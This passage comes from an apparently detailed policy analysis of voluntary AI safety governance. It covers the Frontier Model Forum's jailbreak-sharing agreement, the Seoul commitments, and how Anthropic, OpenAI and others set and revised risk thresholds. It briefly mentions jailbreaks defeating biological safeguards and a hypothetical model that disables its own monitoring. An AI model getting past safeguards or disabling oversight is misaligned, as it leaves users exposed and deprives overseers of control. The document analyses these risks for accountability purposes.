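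Suppose Anthropic finds a prompt that gets its model to explain how to culture a dangerous virus. Under the agreement, it can send the prompt to the other five companies, which can test it on their own models. They may use what they receive only for purposes on a fixed list, such as improving safeguards or designing tests, so that no company can exploit the warnings commercially. The arrangement is sensible because the same trick often works on several companies' models, and each company would otherwise have to discover it alone.

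Outsiders can learn very little about how well it works. The Forum's February 2026 *Progress Update* reports that members "have successfully shared" information in the three categories, including collections of jailbreaks, and that this has supported their efforts to make models safer. It does not give the number of warnings, name a company that sent or received one, or describe any flaw fixed as a result. Nobody outside the Forum could tell if a member was benefiting without contributing, as free riders did under Responsible Care.

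The Forum has a good reason to keep the contents of the warnings secret, since attackers could use a public list of working jailbreaks. But it could publish how many warnings members sent each year, how many companies contributed, and how long the recipients took to act, without helping anyone misuse a model.

Governments are also outside the channel. The companies founded the Forum with a mandate to share information among "companies, governments and relevant stakeholders". Three years later, in its *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), the Forum was still planning to "explore appropriate information sharing with government partners" and to invite other AI companies to take part. Meserole told Congress that many developers already have their own voluntary channels to the US government. Those help, but a company that briefs officials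 separately chooses what they hear about it, while officials in a shared channel would also hear what its competitors had found.

### Using the Forum against copying

In 2026 the members found a use for the Forum that fit both their commercial interests and their safety arguments. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were sharing information through it to detect Chinese competitors copying their models, according to unnamed sources in Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026). In this kind of copying, called distillation, a developer sends a powerful model a very large number of questions and trains a cheaper model on the answers. Many companies legitimately distill their own models, but the three companies' terms of service forbid competitors from distilling theirs.

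Meserole presented distillation to Congress mainly as a safety problem. A distilled copy acquires the original's abilities but not its safeguards, and once someone releases it openly, anybody can use it to plan a cyberattack. That argument is sound, but Meserole also said that leading foreign models, once 12 to 18 months behind American ones, were now only about four to six months behind, and suggested that distillation was part of the reason. A shrinking lead costs the members money even if the copies are harmless.

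The cooperation seems to have been narrower than Bloomberg's headline implies. At the hearing transcribed in *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security* (Hendrix, 2026), Meserole said that antitrust law had forced the Forum to be cautious even in discussing how to identify distillation, and that it had not discussed how to counter it at all. The two accounts are compatible if the companies compared signs of distillation and then decided separately how to respond.

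### Which way the Forum pushes the law

The Forum has a policy against lobbying, although its 501(c)(6) tax status, the one American trade associations use, would allow it to lobby. In its first tax return, it declared spending no more than $2,000 on lobbying. Its members have their own lobbyists and do not need the Forum to lobby for them.

It does advise governments, however. Between September 2024 and March 2026 it submitted five comments to American authorities, on subjects such as the misuse of models, testing standards and the security of AI agents. In one, a response to the Trump administration's request for ideas on AI policy, it encouraged the government to build its own expertise in testing models, according to Meserole. This counts in the Forum's favour, because a government that can test models depends less on what companies choose to tell it, and a trade body that wanted to keep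 regulators ignorant would be unlikely to encourage that.

In its May 2026 brief on incident reporting, the Forum accepts that the law may require companies to report serious incidents to a public authority, but asks for limits on that duty. It wants narrow definitions, which lawmakers would develop with input from the companies that have to report, and deadlines that allow time for thorough analysis. Companies would report near misses and early warning signs mostly through voluntary channels. The Forum also says that telling another company about a problem should not by itself create a duty to tell the government.

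Together, these requests would favour the industry, although each has a reasonable argument behind it. If companies had to report every oddity, officials could miss the serious cases among the trivial ones. If a warning to a competitor automatically became a report to a regulator, companies would send fewer warnings. But suppose a model under test disables its own monitoring and an engineer notices before any harm occurs. Under the kind of law the Forum describes, the developer might tell five competitors in confidence and have no duty to tell the government. INPO, by contrast, tells the federal regulator about serious problems.

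In his written testimony, Meserole promised not to advocate specific policy measures, but then recommended that policymakers strengthen existing channels "rather than creating entirely new channels". He argued that building on trusted relationships would be faster and more effective than starting new institutions. He also asked for clearer guidance on antitrust, export controls, and when the public could obtain information that companies give the government voluntarily. Advice against new institutions is hard to distinguish from a policy position, even if it does not mention a bill. The Forum also has a stake in whether policymakers follow this advice, because it runs one of the existing channels.

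Some members of the subcommittee wanted more than voluntary cooperation. Delia Ramirez, its senior Democrat, called for legal duties with real consequences and "no voluntary pledges as we've seen". Seth Magaziner, also a Democrat, asked whether the government's vetting of new models should be compulsory. Meserole said that any such work needed people with the right expertise, but did not take a side on whether it should be compulsory.

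This record shows that the Forum tries to shape rules in ways its members would like. It does not meet Carpenter and Moss's standard for capture, because it contains no evidence that the Forum changed a rule.

### What a trade body may do to its members

Antitrust law constrains any industry body that tries to punish a member, because it forbids competitors to agree on unreasonable restraints of trade. In 1941, the US Supreme Court ruled against a guild of American dress manufacturers whose members refused to sell to shops that stocked copies of their designs. The guild inspected the shops, audited its members' books and fined members who broke the boycott. It argued that copying was wrong and that it was protecting its industry, but the court held that this did not excuse the boycott.

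AI companies would face a similar risk if they jointly cut off customers whom they suspected of distillation. If the six members agreed not to release any model above a certain level of capability, a court might see the agreement as a safety measure or as competitors restricting supply. The companies can't know in advance which view a court would take, so their lawyers have good reason to advise caution. Meserole told the subcommittee that the current guidance was unclear about what the companies could do.

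The law still leaves a trade body with some powers. In a 1985 case about office-supply retailers, the Supreme Court held that expelling a company from a buying cooperative was not automatically illegal. The expelled company normally had to show that the group had market power or controlled something that competitors needed. The American chemical distributors' association operated under the same law when it expelled nine companies. The Forum could probably expel a member that abandoned its safety framework, because a company does not need to belong to the Forum to build or sell AI. The legal position would be less clear if companies could no longer compete safely without the Forum's shared warnings.

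Antitrust law therefore explains why the Forum does not fine its members or organise boycotts, but not why it does not publish the number of shared warnings or say which members follow its guidance. Companies can usually agree to publish facts about safety, as long as they do not use those facts to coordinate prices or output.

### The five questions

Nobody at the Forum can force a member to adopt a stricter threshold. The membership criteria come closest to a binding rule, since they require a company to publish guidelines on risk, but they leave the content to the company. Members also decide what to report, because the information-sharing agreement enables them to send warnings but, as far as the Forum has described it, does not oblige them to send any particular one.

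No independent person checks the members' claims on the Forum's behalf. The Forum has published a technical report on outside assessments, and a company must support such work to join, but it does not commission assessments of its members or have a published right to see their evidence.

A company that left would lose access to the shared warnings and suffer some embarrassment. The warnings may be very useful to a security team, so leaving would probably hurt a company more than leaving Responsible Care did, where members mainly risked their reputation. A member that stays has less to fear, because the Forum is not known to have expelled anyone and its membership page describes no procedure for it. Even Responsible Care had a stated policy on expulsion.

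There is little sign that the Forum has displaced legislation. California and New York have passed laws on frontier AI since it was founded, and nothing in its published comments shows an attempt to stop them. The Forum is more likely to influence the details of such laws. Meserole told Congress that an American standards committee, INCITS, was turning the idea of safety frameworks into a formal standard, and that the Forum contributes to such work. If a legislature later copies that standard into law, voluntary practices that six companies worked out among themselves could become compulsory for everyone. Whether that law was good would depend on how strict the practices were and whether anyone outside the industry had been able to change them.

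By these tests the Forum is weak by design, not captured.

### A place to share knowledge

The Forum's best defence is that its founders did not set it up to police anyone. On its early web page, they called it "one vehicle for cross-organizational discussions and actions" on AI safety. The nearest American equivalents are the information-sharing centres where companies in industries such as banking and energy warn each other about cyberattacks, and few people criticise those centres for failing to punish their members. Companies also speak more freely when the listener cannot fine them, so a forum that tried to inspect its members might receive fewer warnings.

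This defence is largely right, but it has two limits. First, the founders promised more than sharing knowledge. Their joint statement, which Google published, described a body focused on "ensuring safe and responsible development" of frontier models, and a body that can only share knowledge cannot ensure that anyone uses it. Second, a safety record is a condition of joining, so a company can cite its membership as proof of one, although the Forum does not publish the evidence behind its admission decisions.

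The Forum also falls short in informing governments. Meserole told the subcommittee that new AI capabilities had surprised policymakers for the third time in three or four years, although experts in the field had expected them. The first surprise, the release of ChatGPT, came before the Forum existed. The other two, the Chinese model DeepSeek and the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, came afterwards. Officials are partly to blame, because they could have read the Forum's public briefs, but its most sensitive information goes only to its six members.

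If the Forum is a place to share knowledge, some other body has to set binding thresholds and check that companies comply with them. Three of the Forum's founders appear to agree, since they are planning a separate standards authority.

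## The Seoul commitments: thresholds that each company sets for itself

Unlike the Forum's guidance, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments include a promise to hold back a model that is too dangerous. But each company chooses its own threshold and judges for itself whether a model has reached it.

### Three outcomes and eight commitments

The text, which AGORA reproduces, sets three broad outcomes. Companies should manage the risks of their frontier models effectively, be accountable for doing so, and be appropriately open about it with outsiders, including governments. Eight numbered commitments fill in the details:

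| Commitment | What the company promises | Room for judgement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| I | To assess a model's risks before release | Assessment before and during training only "as appropriate" |
| II | To set thresholds of intolerable risk and check whether a model has breached them | Input from governments "as appropriate" |
| III | To explain how its safeguards will keep risk within the thresholds | No minimum standard for a safeguard |
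| IV | To go ahead with a model only if the remaining risk would stay below the thresholds | The company assesses the remaining risk |
| V | To keep investing in better assessments and safeguards | No amount |
| VI | To assign people and resources to commitments I to V | "Sufficient" resources, with no definition |
| VII | To tell the public how it carries out the commitments | Exceptions for dangerous or commercially sensitive details |
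| VIII | To explain how outsiders help assess its models and its framework | Only "if at all" |

Commitments III and IV protect nobody if the thresholds set under commitment II are wrong. Companies should set these thresholds with input from "trusted actors", including, where appropriate, their home governments (those of the countries where they have their headquarters), but even these governments can only advise. None of the first sixteen signatories was based in Britain, so the British government was not a home government to any of them.

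A company must also explain how it arrived at its thresholds and give examples of situations it would find intolerable. It can base a threshold on what a model can do, an estimate of risk, the safeguards in place or where people use the model. That flexibility is reasonable in a young science, but it makes companies' thresholds hard to compare.

Under Commitment IV, the strictest, a company promises "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if safeguards cannot keep the risk below the thresholds. There is no exception for a company whose rivals carry on. Few companies have written this promise into their own policies. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve frameworks that companies had published by December 2025. It also found that nine of the twelve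 had conditions for halting deployment and eight had conditions for halting development, but only six had both: those of Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

The text's final sentence states that it "should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached", but does not specify who should be able to do this. The sentence adds little if only the company can tell. For outsiders to tell as well, a threshold has to be precise enough for two people with the same evidence to reach the same answer.

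Another clause allows companies' approaches to "evolve" as the science develops, provided that they publish the changes and their reasons. A clause like this was necessary, since thresholds from 2024 were bound to go out of date. But it applies to the approaches "detailed in paragraphs I-VIII", which covers all eight commitments. Read literally, it leaves only the three broad outcomes fixed. A company could revise even its promise to hold back a dangerous model without anyone's approval, as long as it published the change and explained why.

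### A biological weapons threshold at two companies

Anthropic and OpenAI both have a threshold for models that could help an amateur make a biological weapon. Under Anthropic's current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a model crosses it if it can "significantly help" people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use a chemical or biological weapon with serious potential for catastrophic damage. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) calls the equivalent level "High", which a model reaches if it can give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create a known biological or chemical threat.

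"Counterfactual" here means compared with what the novice could have done using the tools available in 2021. If OpenAI instead compared each new model with whatever was already on the market, including rival chatbots, a dangerous model could pass because it was only slightly more dangerous than the last one.

Neither company commits to a particular test score. One common test is an uplift trial, in which some people attempt a task with the model's help and others without it. According to METR, Anthropic used such trials on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, along with sets of biology questions and tests of whether the model could automate parts of acquiring a pathogen. In a hypothetical trial, volunteers with only the internet might get 30% of the steps in a laboratory plan right, and volunteers with the model 50%. Whether that 20-point difference is "significant" or "meaningful" is a matter of opinion,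 and the company decides.

Anthropic used to specify its tests in advance but stopped in October 2024, because fixed tests could miss new dangers or raise false alarms. It then required its staff to make the case that a model was far enough from a threshold. This rightly puts the burden of proof on the company, but it also makes it harder for an outsider to show that the company was wrong.

Anthropic's safeguards are more concrete than OpenAI's. A model that crosses the threshold must have what Anthropic calls ASL-3 protections, which include classifiers (separate programs that scan conversations and block dangerous ones), payments to people who find jailbreaks, and security against theft of the model. Anthropic promises to keep these protections at least as robust as they are now. OpenAI requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before it releases a model, and lists measures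 that might do so. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, calls these measures fine directions but finds it "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice".

Anthropic's policy becomes less demanding, relative to the danger, at its next biological threshold. This threshold covers models that could replace one of the few hundred leading specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop a new weapon, with consequences comparable to Covid-19 or worse. Anthropic plans to extend protections of at least ASL-3 strength to more uses of its models and to advise policymakers on detecting such threats. The policy also recommends that all developers make a strong argument that even well-resourced attackers could not reliably get past their defences, which would probably mean security at about the fourth of five levels on a scale from the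 research institute RAND. Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit" to following these recommendations unilaterally. The company is unusually candid in publishing this, but it still promises less than it thinks is necessary.

At Anthropic, the chief executive and a "Responsible Scaling Officer" decide whether the risk assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees with no financial stake in the company. The board and the trust must approve the decision only if it depends heavily on the argument that other companies' models are dangerous anyway. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the company's leaders decide, and a board committee can reverse the decision. No government has a vote at either company. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team that assesses these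 risks in July 2026, but the company says the team still exists (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

### The SaferAI study

The most detailed assessment of the frameworks comes from the non-profit SaferAI. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the twelve published frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A firm promise scored higher than a statement that the company "may" do something. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%. Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%.

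A company that copied the best existing clause on every criterion would have scored 54%. This suggests that companies choose to leave many of the gaps, since a competitor has already made the missing promise. However, 16 of the 65 top marks went to companies outside the leading five, and Stelling and colleagues point out that such companies may make ambitious promises more easily because they face less pressure to carry them out.

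All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining their risk tolerance, the most risk they are willing to accept. A full definition states how severe an outcome would be and the highest probability of it that the company will accept. OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic losses run to hundreds of billions of dollars, but it does not state a maximum probability. Its definition is therefore equally compatible with accepting a one-in-a-million chance of such a disaster and a one-in-a-hundred chance. In Basel II, by contrast, officials built the formula around losses that should occur in only one year in a thousand.

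The safeguards have the same problem, since no framework contained a measurable standard for them, such as a jailbreak success rate below 1%. But companies can set numerical thresholds. OpenAI's highest threshold for AI that improves itself includes a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained over several months. The companies did better on procedure, with ten of the twelve scoring at least half marks for explaining how they decide whether to go ahead with a model.

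Stelling and colleagues scored only the companies' frameworks, and they make clear that the scores do not measure how safe the companies are. A company may do more or less than it promises in public. They checked whether a framework contained a threshold, not whether the company had set it at a sensible level. Scoring involved judgement, and other assessors have ranked the companies differently. The benchmark was also deliberately ambitious for such a young industry. The study discloses that SaferAI had helped write the framework of G42, which came third. These problems affect the finding on risk tolerance least, because anyone can check a framework for the missing probability.

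### Promises that depend on rivals

Several companies have reserved the right to relax their safeguards if a competitor behaves badly. In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that it might "adjust" its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable protections (*OpenAI may 'adjust' its safeguards if rivals release 'high-risk' AI*, 2025). It said it would do so only after confirming that the risks had actually changed, and that it would announce the adjustment publicly and keep its own safeguards stricter than the rival's.

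Stelling and colleagues found similar clauses elsewhere. Anthropic's 2025 policy allowed the company to lower its required safeguards if a competitor's recklessness meant that Anthropic's own contribution to the danger "would be small". Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework lets the company consider how much risk it would add to what competitors already pose. Meta's strictest threshold applies only if its model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so it arguably would not apply to a model only as dangerous as one already on the market.

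A serious argument supports these clauses. If anyone can already use a model that explains how to grow a dangerous virus, withholding a second such model protects hardly anybody. It may do harm if the company that withholds it loses customers and influence to a careless competitor.

The danger is that companies could cite one another's weaker safeguards to justify weakening their own. Suppose one developer releases such a model without filters. A second weakens its filters until they are only slightly better than none. A third then compares itself with the first two and does the same. Safeguards across the industry would be much weaker, yet the second and third companies would have fully complied with their frameworks, much as airlines could comply with CORSIA and owe nothing once its baseline had moved. The company that would benefit from an adjustment also decides whether its rival's safeguards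 are comparable, usually with little inside knowledge of them.

OpenAI's conditions would slow this process, because a public announcement invites criticism and OpenAI would still have to keep its safeguards stricter than the rival's. But the second condition is weak if the rival has no safeguards.

### How companies revised their frameworks

OpenAI (2023) called its first framework a "living document", and its main revision came in April 2025. OpenAI described the changes as targeted improvements, including clearer criteria for prioritising capabilities, that drew on its own testing and on outside experts. The revision dropped persuasion from the risks OpenAI tracked. The 2023 version had a top threshold for models that could persuade almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interests. OpenAI said that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm. Zvi Mowshowitz called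 this argument "entirely unpersuasive" in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*.

OpenAI's criteria favour harms that are sudden or irreversible. This sensibly focuses the framework on pandemics and cyberattacks, but almost guarantees that it will exclude slow harms, such as the gradual manipulation of public opinion. The revision also removed a commitment to look for new categories of risk, according to Stelling and colleagues.

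Google DeepMind's changes were less conspicuous. Version 2.0 of its framework gave twice the 2020 to 2024 rate as an example of a model substantially accelerating AI research. Version 3.0 refers only to acceleration "from historical rates". If AI research doubled in speed, an outsider could have cited the earlier example to argue that the company had crossed its threshold, but the company can now reply that it never meant a doubling. Version 3.0 also replaced the names of three internal councils with "appropriate governance function".

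Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for these changes, although the Seoul text requires companies to publish their reasons. They acknowledge that Google DeepMind may have learned from experience, or may have simplified its public document without changing its internal practice. Google DeepMind was also the only company to cover all four risk areas they looked for, including harmful manipulation. The loss of precision is still a step backwards because it makes breaches harder to prove.

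xAI went further. A draft of its framework contained specific capability thresholds, but the final version, published in August 2025, left them out. By then xAI had released Grok 4, whose results on cybersecurity tests exceeded the thresholds in the draft. A company may abandon a draft for good reasons, and xAI may have decided that the tests were poor measures of danger. But it is hard to treat a threshold as a limit if it disappears once a model has passed it.

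### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published nine versions of its policy between September 2023 and July 2026. Some of the changes were small and well explained. In its log of revisions, Anthropic (2026) admits that it once finished a round of tests three days late. It then lengthened the interval between rounds from three months to six, explaining that rushing made the tests worse.

Until February 2026, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy ended this unconditional promise. Anthropic argues that the danger to society depends on all developers together. If it paused while others continued without strong protections, it says, the least careful companies would set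 the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. It concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen", but considers it likely enough to prepare for.

Anthropic now makes three narrower promises about models that cross its threshold for automated AI research:

- If it clearly leads all its competitors, it will delay development as needed until it can argue strongly that it has contained the catastrophic risk, for as long as it keeps its lead.
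- If all its relevant competitors can make such an argument, it will match their standard, and delay its own models until it does.
- If one competitor introduces a better safeguard at a reasonable cost, it will make a significant effort to catch up, though not necessarily delay anything.

The third promise is welcome because it allows a careful rival to raise standards, while the clauses about rivals described above only allow a careless one to lower them. But none of the three commits Anthropic to a delay in the situation it fears most, in which several companies are close together and some are reckless. In that case, Anthropic says only that it would strongly consider a pause.

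This is hard to reconcile with the Seoul promise not to develop a model whose risk exceeds the threshold, because that promise has no exception for what rivals do. But Anthropic did follow the Seoul text's procedure for changing its approach. It published the new version, a record of the changes and a long explanation. Critics can therefore see exactly what Anthropic gave up, which they cannot do for Google DeepMind.

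Although Anthropic has weakened its promises about stopping, it has also committed to telling the public more about the danger. It must publish a risk report every three to six months, and must say when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if competitors' models are just as risky. Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to demand an outside review.

The revision is the clearest case so far of a signatory loosening its own framework, which is at most a borderline case of capture.

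### When a threshold led to safeguards

Companies have acted on their thresholds. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections, which it had never used before. It could no longer rule out that the model could help an amateur make a weapon, though it had not established this. The following month, OpenAI warned that its coming models would probably reach its own high-risk level for biology, as Fortune (2025) reported. In July, it treated ChatGPT Agent, a version of its chatbot that can carry out tasks on a computer, as having reached that level. It activated safeguards as a precaution, though it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm.

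Both companies could have waited for proof but chose not to, which counts against the view that thresholds are merely for show. However, the safeguards cost them fairly little commercially, since both products still went on sale. Eight days before launching Claude Opus 4, Anthropic had also narrowed its ASL-3 security standard to exclude attacks by sophisticated insiders, such as an employee who sets out to steal the model. Anthropic argued that a jailbreak available to many users was a likelier route to a biological weapon than theft by one of a few employees. That is plausible, but the timing raises the suspicion that the company adjusted the standard to what it could meet.

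A more burdensome case followed in 2026, when OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that a forthcoming model, Astra, had reached the "Critical" level for cyberattacks, the top level in its framework. All its earlier models had been at High or below. The framework requires safeguards for Critical models during development, whether or not the company plans to release them. Kanchwala's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that OpenAI paused some of its frontier training. Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company's new monitoring added about 20% to the computing power it needed.

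On 1 September 2026, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* that the model had crossed the threshold. With the right tools, it could find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them in many well-protected systems without human guidance. OpenAI strengthened the safeguards for the release instead of cancelling it.

This is the best evidence that a threshold can force a company to make a real sacrifice, but the threshold was not the only pressure on OpenAI. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* also cites a recent incident in which an evaluation of its models led to a breach of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. That incident might have led a company to tighten its monitoring even without a framework. OpenAI also announced in August that it was rewriting the framework. The new version could be stricter or looser, but either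 way a company can change its limits just as a model reaches them.

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research shows how much depends on judgement. A model, or the company's research as a whole, crosses it if AI is plausibly responsible for doubling the pace of AI progress. Anthropic revised the definition in April and July 2026, and in August it reported an acceleration of less than a factor of two. According to Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, METR saw the unredacted report and calculated a factor of 1.97 from Anthropic's own figures. METR thought Anthropic might plausibly have crossed the threshold by mid-July, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not.

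On 10 November, in a filing for its planned share offering, Anthropic declared that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current ones. Acting on a forecast is wise when the evidence arrives late, and a company trying to avoid its own rules would probably not have volunteered such a declaration. But Anthropic has not published enough of its forecasts for outsiders to check the decision. Crossing the threshold also does not require it to stop. In the filing, Anthropic said it was still "evaluating the implications", and its plan at this level is to log and monitor all its critical AI development, step up security research and alignment testing, and publish the results for outside review.

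At the end of November, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety measures could keep up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) also announced a delay of at least six weeks in training the next model. These steps were probably a greater sacrifice for the company than anything its thresholds had required before. But Amodei presented them as voluntary and in support of future legislation, so they are evidence of what Anthropic's leaders were willing to do that month, not of what its framework would make less willing leaders do.

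### How far the comparison with banks holds

Banks under Basel II and AI companies under the Seoul commitments share a conflict of interest, because each measures the risk it creates and saves money if the measurement is lower. In both cases, a small judgement can change what is required. Halving an estimate of default risk cut a bank's capital requirement by a quarter. An AI company avoids the required safeguards altogether if it decides that a model's help to novices falls just short of "significant".

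Under the Seoul commitments, AI companies have far more formal freedom than the banks had. A bank supplied only its estimates, while an AI company chooses the test, the threshold, the safeguard and the wording of the rule that connects them. Nobody outside the company can use the commitments to force it to make any of these stricter. If supervisors could not prevent banks from understating risk, there is little reason to expect better results without a supervisor.

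The known cases suggest the opposite. Banks understated risk most where they had most to gain, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI declared thresholds crossed before they had proof. The difference may reflect many employees' fear of the risks they are measuring. But the known cases may be misleading, because companies announce when they decide that a model has crossed a threshold, while the public usually can't detect a wrong decision that a model has not crossed one. Most of the cases also come from the two companies with the highest scores in the SaferAI study.

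Behn and colleagues could eventually find the errors in banks' estimates by checking them against the record of loan defaults. There is no such record for AI-assisted pandemics, so a threshold that is too high could go unnoticed until the disaster it was supposed to prevent happens.

The closest substitute is Plosser and Santos's method of comparing different banks' estimates for the same borrower. An independent body could run the same biological test on every company's models and check whether models with similar results received different ratings. It would need access to the models before release, including versions without safeguards, and some agreement on what the ratings mean. Currently, one company's "High" and another's "ASL-3" trigger overlapping but different measures.

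Bank regulators eventually gave up trying to make every estimate of risk accurate and added an output floor, which limits how much a bank can gain from a low estimate. The equivalent for AI would be a minimum set of safeguards for every frontier model, whatever the developer's own tests show. Anthropic's promise never to let its ASL-3 protections weaken is a private version of this, but it covers only one company, and Anthropic can revise it with its own board's approval.

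## The Seoul commitments: delivery, self-reporting and outside checks

The only Seoul promise with a deadline was to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit of February 2025. By December 2025, twelve of the twenty signatories had published one. The other eight faced no visible penalty, and no organisation was responsible for following up with them.

### Who published a framework

METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a running list of the documents, included twelve companies in December 2025: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Six other signatories had published nothing of the kind: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, Zhipu AI and the Technology Innovation Institute, a research centre in Abu Dhabi. Of the remaining two, IBM had published a summary of its existing practices, and Samsung a safety framework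 for AI that runs on its devices. Some of these eight may have published a frontier framework during 2026, but they would have been at least ten months late.

The Seoul text requires thresholds, but three of the twelve frameworks (those of Cohere, Naver and Nvidia) had no capability thresholds, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. A stricter count that excludes these three leaves nine of the twenty companies. One of the nine, xAI, had only a draft ready for the Paris summit and published its final version six months later.

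The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, was harsher still. About a week after the summit, it reported that most of the original sixteen signatories, including Meta, xAI and Mistral, had not fully kept the promise. Anyone can check METR's count of which companies have a document. The Midas Project judged whether each document did what the company had promised, so its verdicts depend partly on how strictly one reads the text.

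All six members of the Frontier Model Forum delivered, and none of the three Chinese signatories (01.AI, MiniMax and Zhipu) did. The Forum may have helped, since it requires its members to publish guidelines on risk. But its members are also among the richest signatories, with the most staff to write such a document and the most critics likely to read it.

The Chinese companies had other authorities to satisfy. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) describes a separate set of safety commitments that seventeen Chinese companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, signed in December 2024 under a state-backed industry alliance. Chinese rules also require providers of many public AI services to register their models and pass a security assessment before release. These rules deal mainly with content and ordinary security, not catastrophes.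 Still, a Beijing company that already answers to a Chinese regulator may have seen little reason to write a second document for the British and South Korean governments.

Several of the eight make smaller or more specialised models, and some could reply that they build no frontier AI. That would excuse them from testing frontier models against thresholds, but it is a poor excuse for not publishing a framework. The named companies promised one without exception, and they knew what they built when they signed.

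### What default cost

These companies failed to meet their commitments without any consequence that an outsider can identify. The Seoul text has no penalty and no procedure for removing a signatory. The UK government's page for the commitments records only one change since publication, on 7 February 2025, when officials added the late joiners. A company that published nothing is therefore on the same official list as one that published a detailed framework and revised it several times. In the Midas Project's announcement, Jimmy Pham asked governments and civil society to stop companies from profiting from the reputation they gain through promises they don't keep. Responsible Care had the same problem with members that adopted its code but did little to follow it.

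Bad publicity is the most obvious possible penalty for not publishing a framework. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, an American group that campaigns against the race to build superintelligence, published its latest grades for AI companies. Mistral failed, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). But xAI, which had published a framework, also failed, as did DeepSeek, which never signed the Seoul commitments. Anthropic came first with a C+. These grades would not show a company deciding whether to write a framework that it would benefit from publishing one.

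The law may have had more effect than the Seoul deadline. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published fuller frameworks as American and European compliance dates approached. The timing is only suggestive, since companies also had newer models to write about. But the compliance dates carried legal consequences, unlike the Seoul deadline, which was set for the Paris summit.

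### No one to collect the frameworks

The British and South Korean governments tied the deadline to a summit rather than an institution. The UK government announced that companies would release their thresholds ahead of the summit in France, but did not say who would read them. The commitments mention an "appointed body" once, as a possible recipient of details too sensitive to publish, without appointing one.

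They also rely on the companies' home governments. The British and South Korean governments received the promises, but only two of the twenty signatories, Naver and Samsung, are South Korean, and none is British. Eleven are American. Even in South Korea, Samsung faced no public consequence for publishing a framework on a different subject.

At the next summit, in New Delhi in February 2026, companies turned to other subjects, making commitments on data about how people use AI and on testing models in more languages. Both are worthwhile, because governments know little about what people do with these systems, and safeguards that work in English can fail in a language the developer hardly tested. But the commitments did not set a new date for the missing frameworks. Even CORSIA, for all its faults, comes up for review every three years, when its members have to decide whether to change it.

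Private groups have filled part of the gap. METR counts the frameworks, and SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute grade the companies. But they work mostly from what the companies publish, and no company has to answer them.

### What self-reporting allows

Commitment VII asks companies to be open with the public about how they carry out the other promises. But a company may withhold information if publishing it would increase risk, or if it would reveal sensitive commercial information to a degree the company itself judges "disproportionate to the societal benefit".

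Suppose a company's testers find that a known jailbreak defeats its biological safeguards one time in twenty. Publishing that figure could encourage an attacker or help a competitor's sales team, and the company can cite either reason for withholding it. An outsider who finds no figure in the safety report cannot tell whether the company had a good reason to leave it out, was hiding a bad result or never ran the test. According to the text that AGORA reproduces, the company should still share such details with trusted parties, including its home government, but again only "as appropriate".

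Commitment VIII requires companies to explain "how, if at all," governments, academics and others help to assess their models, their frameworks and whether they follow those frameworks. It does not require any outside checks, so a company could comply in full by stating that it has none. That statement would still be informative, and few companies would want to make it.

The introduction to the commitments also lists eight current best practices that the signatories say they will follow. One is to report publicly what a model can do, where it falls short and what people should and should not use it for. Companies usually do this in a "model card" or "system card", which also summarises safety tests. The list gives no deadline for the report.

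### The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro

That omission caused an argument in 2025. On 25 March, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without publishing a model card. It said the model beat its rivals on industry tests by "meaningful margins", and within days it opened the model to all free users of its Gemini app, who number in the hundreds of millions.

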